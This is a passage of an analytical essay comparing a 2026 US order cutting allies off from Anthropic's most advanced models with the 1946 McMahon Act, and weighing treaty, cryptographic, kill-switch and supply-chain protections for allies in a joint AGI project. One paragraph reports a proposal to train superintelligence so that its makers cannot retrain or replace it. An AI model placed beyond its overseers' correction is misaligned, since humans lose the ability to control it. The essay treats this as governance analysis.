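Soon after Lutnick issued the June order, The Economist compared it with the McMahon Act in an article that the Australian site The Nightly republished as *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models*. The magazine first considered encryption as a precedent. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of public-key cryptography, which protects digital communications, as if it were a weapon, until campaigners won the right to sell most of it abroad. The Economist thought nuclear technology was a closer match, because AI has far more uses than encryption and the United States clearly leads in AI. It then described how the United States shut Britain out in 1946 and eventually let it back in.

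The same article gives several reasons for caution. The government may have been using export controls as a convenient way to attack Anthropic, with foreigners as "collateral damage". A former British intelligence official expected spy agencies to regain access and said talks had already begun. The ban might not keep foreigners out, since hackers can buy American identities on the black market. The comparison with 1946 also depends on what the allies lost and what they had contributed beforehand.

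### A law and a letter

Only Congress could change the McMahon Act, whereas in 2026 a single government department imposed and withdrew the controls by letter. Lawyers were unsure it had that power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think-tank, guessed that the department had relied on the regulations that limit sales of AI chips to China. Export specialists told Reuters that the legal footing was shaky, because customers use these models remotely and nobody ships them abroad.

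The legal form largely explains why one exclusion lasted almost twelve years and the other eighteen days. Another reason is that the June order cut Americans off from both models along with everyone else. More than eighty cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to drop the controls. The McMahon Act did not deprive American weapon designers of anything they used, so they had much less reason to fight it.

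This protection for foreigners was partly an accident. Anthropic shut out its American customers because it could not tell them apart from foreign ones. A company that could check nationality quickly could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and American businesses would then have little reason to complain.

### Know-how and access

The McMahon Act withheld know-how, while the June order withheld the use of a finished product. Allied users had never received Fable 5's model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and let whoever holds them run it. Their subscriptions also didn't teach them how to train such a model.

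They also had substitutes. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and European officials could still use a specialised cybersecurity model from OpenAI. The signatories of the open letter considered Anthropic's new models only a modest advance on their rivals, including a Chinese model that anyone could download. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The comparison may be fair about their power, but in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so Britain could not get even an older one from another country.

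Britain lost less in June 2026 than in 1946, but in one respect losing a service is worse than losing access to secrets. After 1946 British scientists could still use what they had learned at Los Alamos, whereas a hospital or bank that uses a model over the internet keeps nothing when the supplier switches it off. The Next Web described British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers whose tools stopped working without warning.

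### Partners and customers

Britain felt wronged in 1946 because it had contributed to a joint project. Most foreign users of Fable 5, by contrast, had only bought access, and Anthropic had chosen the organisations that used Mythos 5. Both groups could complain of a broken service, but neither had a claim to a share in the technology.

AISI comes closest to the position of the wartime British scientists. Its staff had put time and skill into testing Fable 5's safeguards, and three days after the launch they could no longer use the model. In September the White House objected to AISI seeing new models before American agencies did, even though the institute's testing was useful to the companies. This resembles the 1942 American decision to restrict exchange with a partner that officials thought they no longer needed. The resemblance is limited because AISI tests models but has no part in developing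 them.

The 2026 events therefore provide little evidence of how the United States would treat a government that had helped pay for and build an AGI system. Such a government would have a stronger moral claim than AISI, but Britain had that kind of claim in 1946 and Congress still passed the Act.

### Foreigners or one company?

Some evidence supports The Economist's suspicion that the government's real target was Anthropic. In February the administration tried to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The day after the June order, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, boasted of having thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. If the order was part of that dispute, allies could expect better treatment once the dispute ended.

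Later events fit this explanation less well. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that, a week after the order, Trump said he did not regard Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly". By the end of the month, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. The September request about AISI also covered OpenAI. Hostility to Anthropic may explain why the first order was so abrupt, but by autumn the administration was restricting foreign access to other companies' models too.

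Congress wrote the McMahon Act mainly to settle who would control atomic energy at home, and Britain lost access because the law made no exception for allies. An ally can suffer the same way in a dispute between Washington and an AI company, so the domestic nature of the 2026 quarrel distinguishes it less sharply from 1946 than it first appears to.

### Foreign staff

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told The Economist that barring foreign nationals from a model would be "totally untenable" in the long term. She argued that American AI companies employ so many foreigners that such a ban would in effect stop the company from doing any more research and development.

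Her argument is convincing against the June order as Lutnick wrote it, but American companies' need for foreign researchers gives allied governments much less protection. The Commerce Department could license a company's foreign employees while keeping the model from foreign ministries, armies and testing institutes. Groves had drawn similar lines between groups of British scientists during the war. The companies will also need foreign researchers only as long as people do the research. If Aschenbrenner is right that AI will take over most of that work, this protection will shrink as the technology approaches AGI.

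### Would allies be safer under a law?

A short-lived executive order does less damage than a twelve-year law, but it can leave allies' access less secure. British ministers could read the McMahon Act and plan accordingly. In 2026 American policy on allied access changed five times in four months: the order of 12 June, the partial return for Americans, the lifting of the controls, the September request and its reported reversal. Foreign governments could not look up the conditions they had to meet at any point in that period, whereas Britain could look up the "substantial progress" test in 1958.

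Observers with different sympathies made this complaint. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had shown it was willing to cut off foreign access to America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

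Predictability has limited value if the rule is bad. The McMahon Act was clear, but it excluded Britain. In 2026 the administration could correct its course within weeks because it did not need Congress. A statute would help allies only if it gave them a right of access, and the one Congress passed in 1946 denied it.

AI also develops so quickly that eighteen days matter more than they might seem to. Anthropic released versions of Mythos in April and June and had another by September, so the June controls covered a noticeable part of the time that one version was the most advanced. The effect could be much greater if AI speeds up its own development. A stock of atomic bombs did not help physicists design the next one, but a sufficiently capable AI system could do much of the research for its successor. Whoever had the best system would then improve fastest. The Economist noted that many people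 in the industry think this is entirely possible, and that it could make an American lead "unassailable". Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months in superintelligence could decide a war.

The shutdown of June 2026 did not put allies behind in this way, because American customers also had no access for the first two weeks. The gap opened only after 26 June, when American organisations had Mythos 5 and most foreign ones were still waiting. In a joint AGI project, the leading partner could keep using the system from the day it shut the others out. Britain took five years to follow the United States from a fission bomb to a true hydrogen bomb, and it was still able to earn renewed American cooperation. An ally trying to catch up with AI that was improving itself might be further behind after five months than at the start.

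## What could stop a joint AGI project from shutting out its junior partners?

A country shut out of a joint AGI project might never catch up, so it would need protection in place before it joined. It could seek that protection in the project's rules and mechanisms, in the ability to build frontier models without the United States, or in control over supplies that the United States cannot do without.

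### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, published a draft treaty for a joint AGI project, which he called work in progress. He names the risk that the United States might defect and take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network.

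Nine countries would found the project. Five are the Five Eyes members, including Britain, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of chips. The founders would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Voting power would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote.

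Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would be almost 15 percentage points short of two-thirds, which is about as much as the other founders hold together. The allies could never outvote the United States, because they would have 48% at most.

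If companies buy the equity on open sale, the United States could hold two-thirds of the votes by itself, because on one reading of the draft, company shares don't count toward the total. If companies bought all 23 points, countries would hold 77 points of voting equity and the United States 52 of them, or about 67.5%. The only check on the United States would then be the need to win over five other founders. Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen. But the draft is unclear about whether the 10% set aside for rule-keeping countries carries votes, and if it does not, 12 points would be enough.

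MacAskill dropped the count of founders from the treaty text in his appendix, where major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need only two-thirds of the votes. A United States with 67.5% of the votes could therefore rewrite the whole agreement by itself. A country invited to join should insist on putting the founders' count into the treaty.

### Splitting the model weights

Voting rights give junior partners little protection if the partner that holds the computers can ignore the vote. MacAskill therefore proposes placing half the project's computing power outside the United States. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that unlocking them would take six founders.

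MacAskill suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. If two people must cooperate to recover a secret number, the number is set as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point on the line. Together they can draw the line and find the number, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people instead of two, the line is replaced with a curve that takes six points to determine. Each of the nine founders would hold one point on the curve, and any six could work out the number, which would be the key to the encrypted weights.

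This protects the allies as a group better than it protects any one of them. The United States and five allies could unlock the weights without Britain, so Britain would need the support of three other founders to prevent that. Six allies could also unlock the weights without the United States. American legislators might find that hard to accept, given how angry their predecessors were in 1947 about Britain's veto over the bomb.

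Encryption also protects stored weights better than weights in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to train or run it. Once six founders had unlocked the weights for ordinary work, usable copies would exist in data centres in the United States, probably held by an American company. Secure chips can make copying harder, but the partner that controls the data centres would have plenty of time to try.

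### Kill switches

The leaders of every founding country would also have kill switches for the data centres. A kill switch would let a country shut the system down, but would not guarantee that it could use the system. Britain could stop the United States from keeping AGI to itself, but Britain would lose the system too. The threat of a shutdown would deter Washington only if British leaders seemed willing to carry it out, and only until someone copied the weights to a data centre without a switch.

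MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept this arrangement. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. Washington would find that easier to accept because it would keep its own chips even if its partners destroyed theirs, but the threat would deter it less for the same reason.

A writer in Forethought's newsletter suggests building the promise into the AI, by training superintelligence either to keep access equal or to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. The writer acknowledges that the promise would bind only if the Americans could not retrain or replace the system, even by passing new laws. They would in effect be handing political and military power to an AI permanently, and their allies would find it very hard to check that they had done so.

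### Could Congress override the treaty?

Congress overrode the Quebec Agreement without knowing it existed. It could hardly do that to a public treaty, which two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve, but it could still override one knowingly. Since the 1880s the US Supreme Court has held that when a treaty conflicts with a later act of Congress, American courts must apply the act. The United States would be violating the treaty under international law, but the American company running the project would have to obey Congress. A second McMahon Act could therefore bar that company from sharing AGI secrets with the other founders.

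Congress can order an American company to stop sharing. The physical safeguards are useful in that case, despite their flaws, because Congress cannot make the Dutch government hand over its part of a key.

The treaty's timetable is another weakness. MacAskill proposes an interim agreement, to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also began with an interim agreement, and the allies gained when it was replaced. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with about 60% of the votes in 1964 and accepted a cap of 40% in the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. Both sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so waiting helped the allies. After AGI the American lead might grow, and the allies would then be renegotiating from their weakest position.

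Intelsat is good evidence that the United States does not always shut its partners out. The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but it shared control because it wanted to win over other countries in the Cold War and needed them to accept ground stations. However, the armed forces had their own satellites, so Washington could share the commercial system without giving away its military one. An AGI system would have both commercial and military uses, and nobody could separate them as neatly.

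### An allied frontier model

Having its own bomb helped Britain regain nuclear cooperation with the United States. Members of MacAskill's proposed project would have given up comparable leverage, the freedom to build the most powerful AI independently, because the draft treaty would bar them from training any model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations without the project's approval.

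A country that wanted to keep the option open would need partners and a lot of money. Shortly after the June 2026 order, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think-tank, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, though he warns that his figures are rough. More than half the money would buy about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres for them. Another $65 billion would go on staff, many of them hired away from American companies, and $80 billion on subsidies and payments to keep voters from turning against the project.

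Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Washington could also tempt members away one at a time with investment and exemptions from export controls, and he gives Britain as an example of a country that might accept. He would therefore have members irrevocably commit most of their money at the start.

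The plan still depends on the United States, the country whose control it is meant to escape. Leicht points out that a government worried enough to restrict American models would hardly let Nvidia supply chips to a foreign project building similar ones. American companies could also refuse to sell the project their AI coding agents, which already do much of the work in a leading lab. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the allies would withhold equipment and materials that American chip companies need if Washington stopped the chips. He hopes that Nvidia would then lobby on their side, but he calls this a highly risky bet. Britain had an easier task in 1947, because it could build its bomb without buying the main parts from the United States.

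Leicht does not expect the project to happen. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), he said that probably no treasury would pay its share today, because the project has no business case and is exposed to American pressure. He also estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

Leicht sees no point in a cheaper model that trails the best by a few months. If the United States hides its most capable systems, followers cannot copy them, and if it doesn't hide them, allies can buy access. The British bomb is a partial counter-example, since Britain was well behind in 1958 and still met the "substantial progress" condition. Leicht would reply that AI differs from bombs because the lab with the best coding agents also improves fastest, which leaves the follower with less to offer each year.

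### The "bridge powers" blueprint

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They argued that "AI bridge powers", countries with strong AI talent and resources but too little scale to compete alone, could produce frontier models together. They projected that the most expensive training run of 2028 would cost about $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster about $21 billion. Europe planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Of the world's 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China.

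Much of the gap between this and Leicht's $500 billion comes from what each estimate includes. Abecassis and colleagues priced one training run and one cluster, and said that leading labs may pay for several a year. Leicht also included years of experiments, salaries and political costs. He wants six times as many chips as the five gigafactories would hold. The blueprint relies on finding new methods to make up for its smaller budget. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work because a richer American lab would probably find them first. Some of the 87 researchers now work in the United States and would have to be persuaded to leave.

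Events since then favour the higher estimate. The European Commission did not open its tender for the gigafactories until 30 July 2026, and offered up to €10 billion in public money, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Five American technology companies may spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure that year. Abecassis and colleagues also concede in their notes that computing power in practice means American chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them.

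They argue more convincingly that the investment would have some value even if the project failed to reach the frontier. It would still train staff and build data centres, and a country with those assets could better judge an American offer, though they would not replace access to AGI.

### Chip-making equipment

In 1947 the United States returned to negotiations because it needed uranium. Allies that rely on leverage today should therefore ask what the United States will still need after AGI.

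The usual candidate is ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) expects American restrictions to tighten if AI progress speeds up, and advises some countries to secure a similar position in the supply chain.

For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials to test whether controlling a chokepoint gives a weaker country leverage over a stronger one. Between 2022 and 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling some of ASML's older machines to China. American officials could have imposed the limits themselves, under a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology. They held back mainly out of respect for their allies, and none of them cited fear of Dutch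 retaliation. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, and the United States could also have retaliated in finance or defence. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives real leverage only if the stronger country cannot easily replace it, would suffer more than the weaker one from losing it, and cannot break the weaker one's resistance by escalating.

Several countries might meet those conditions together. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that allies pool ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy before attempting Leicht's project. If the coalition fell apart, its members would find out after spending much less than $500 billion. Washington might object to the coalition, however. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, telling members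 of an American-led supply chain group that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with its aims. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

This leverage would probably survive the arrival of the first AGI system and then weaken. Forethought notes that the United States could stop depending on ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC if it built its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. Chips already installed keep working after an embargo begins. But an AGI project would probably want many more of them, and new factories take years to build even with good advice from an AI. Allies would have to use their leverage early, while an embargo could still slow the project down.

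### Data centres, factories and people

Allies could also host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to their models, as the Forethought newsletter recommends. AGI would still need electricity to run. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main limit on AI by 2030 and thinks energy may give middle powers their greatest leverage. But Britain is badly placed to benefit. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) warns that British energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular, and recommends building only enough capacity to run critical services.

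A government that hosts an American company's data centre controls the building, but the company is still subject to orders from the US government. If the United States ordered the company to cut off the host, the host could shut off the power but could not make the model work for it. The threat of a shutoff would be serious if a large share of American computing were abroad, but much less so if the company could move the work home.

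Industrial bottlenecks may last longer. In the interview with Reed, Leicht gives the example of medicine. An AI might design a cure, but someone still has to test it and build the plant that makes it. Many of the factories and skilled firms that would turn AI's ideas into products are outside the United States, and AGI would at first make them more valuable. Leicht acknowledges that AGI would also give the United States a reason to rebuild its own industry and cut its allies out, and capable robots would make that easier.

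Foreign talent would lose its value as leverage soonest. MacAskill lists it among the reasons for the United States to join an international project. It is a good reason today, but it would no longer apply once AGI could do the researchers' work. The knowledge of researchers who returned home would also go out of date much faster than that of Chadwick and his colleagues did, and they would still need the chips.

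The newsletter's writer thinks allies need a harsher threat, and that the only credible one is to supply chips and equipment to China instead. This would hurt the United States for as long as it and China were rivals. But it would also endanger the American defence guarantees on which most of these allies rely, so it is hard to believe they would do it.

### Belfield's American-led partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) designed a joint project in which the United States would lead a partnership of allied governments and companies. It would inform or consult the others and then decide. The computing clusters would be on American soil, guarded by American security agencies. The allies' main protection would be their freedom to withdraw their money, talent and supplies, so the design relies heavily on the United States needing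 those contributions. Belfield recalls in a footnote that Britain and Canada lost access to the bomb after the war.

An ally's threat to leave would carry weight while the project was still buying chips and hiring researchers. Once a trained AGI system was running in the United States, an ally that left would lose access to it. Belfield's design gives a junior partner less protection at that stage than MacAskill's does, though Washington is much more likely to accept Belfield's.

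Belfield discusses two measures that would help. In a separate proposal on chip security, he describes chips that start a large training run only after every party approves it with a cryptographic signature. Each ally could then veto the training of a new model, but not the use of a finished one. He also suggests the project could send the model weights to licensed organisations in each member country, much as an enrichment plant sends fuel to power stations.

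The Americans would want to monitor those copies closely, and might refuse to send the most capable models. But a copy held in Britain could keep running after a cut-off if Britain had the chips and Washington couldn't disable it remotely. Hospitals and banks would keep their AI tools, and British researchers would have an AGI system to help them build the next one.
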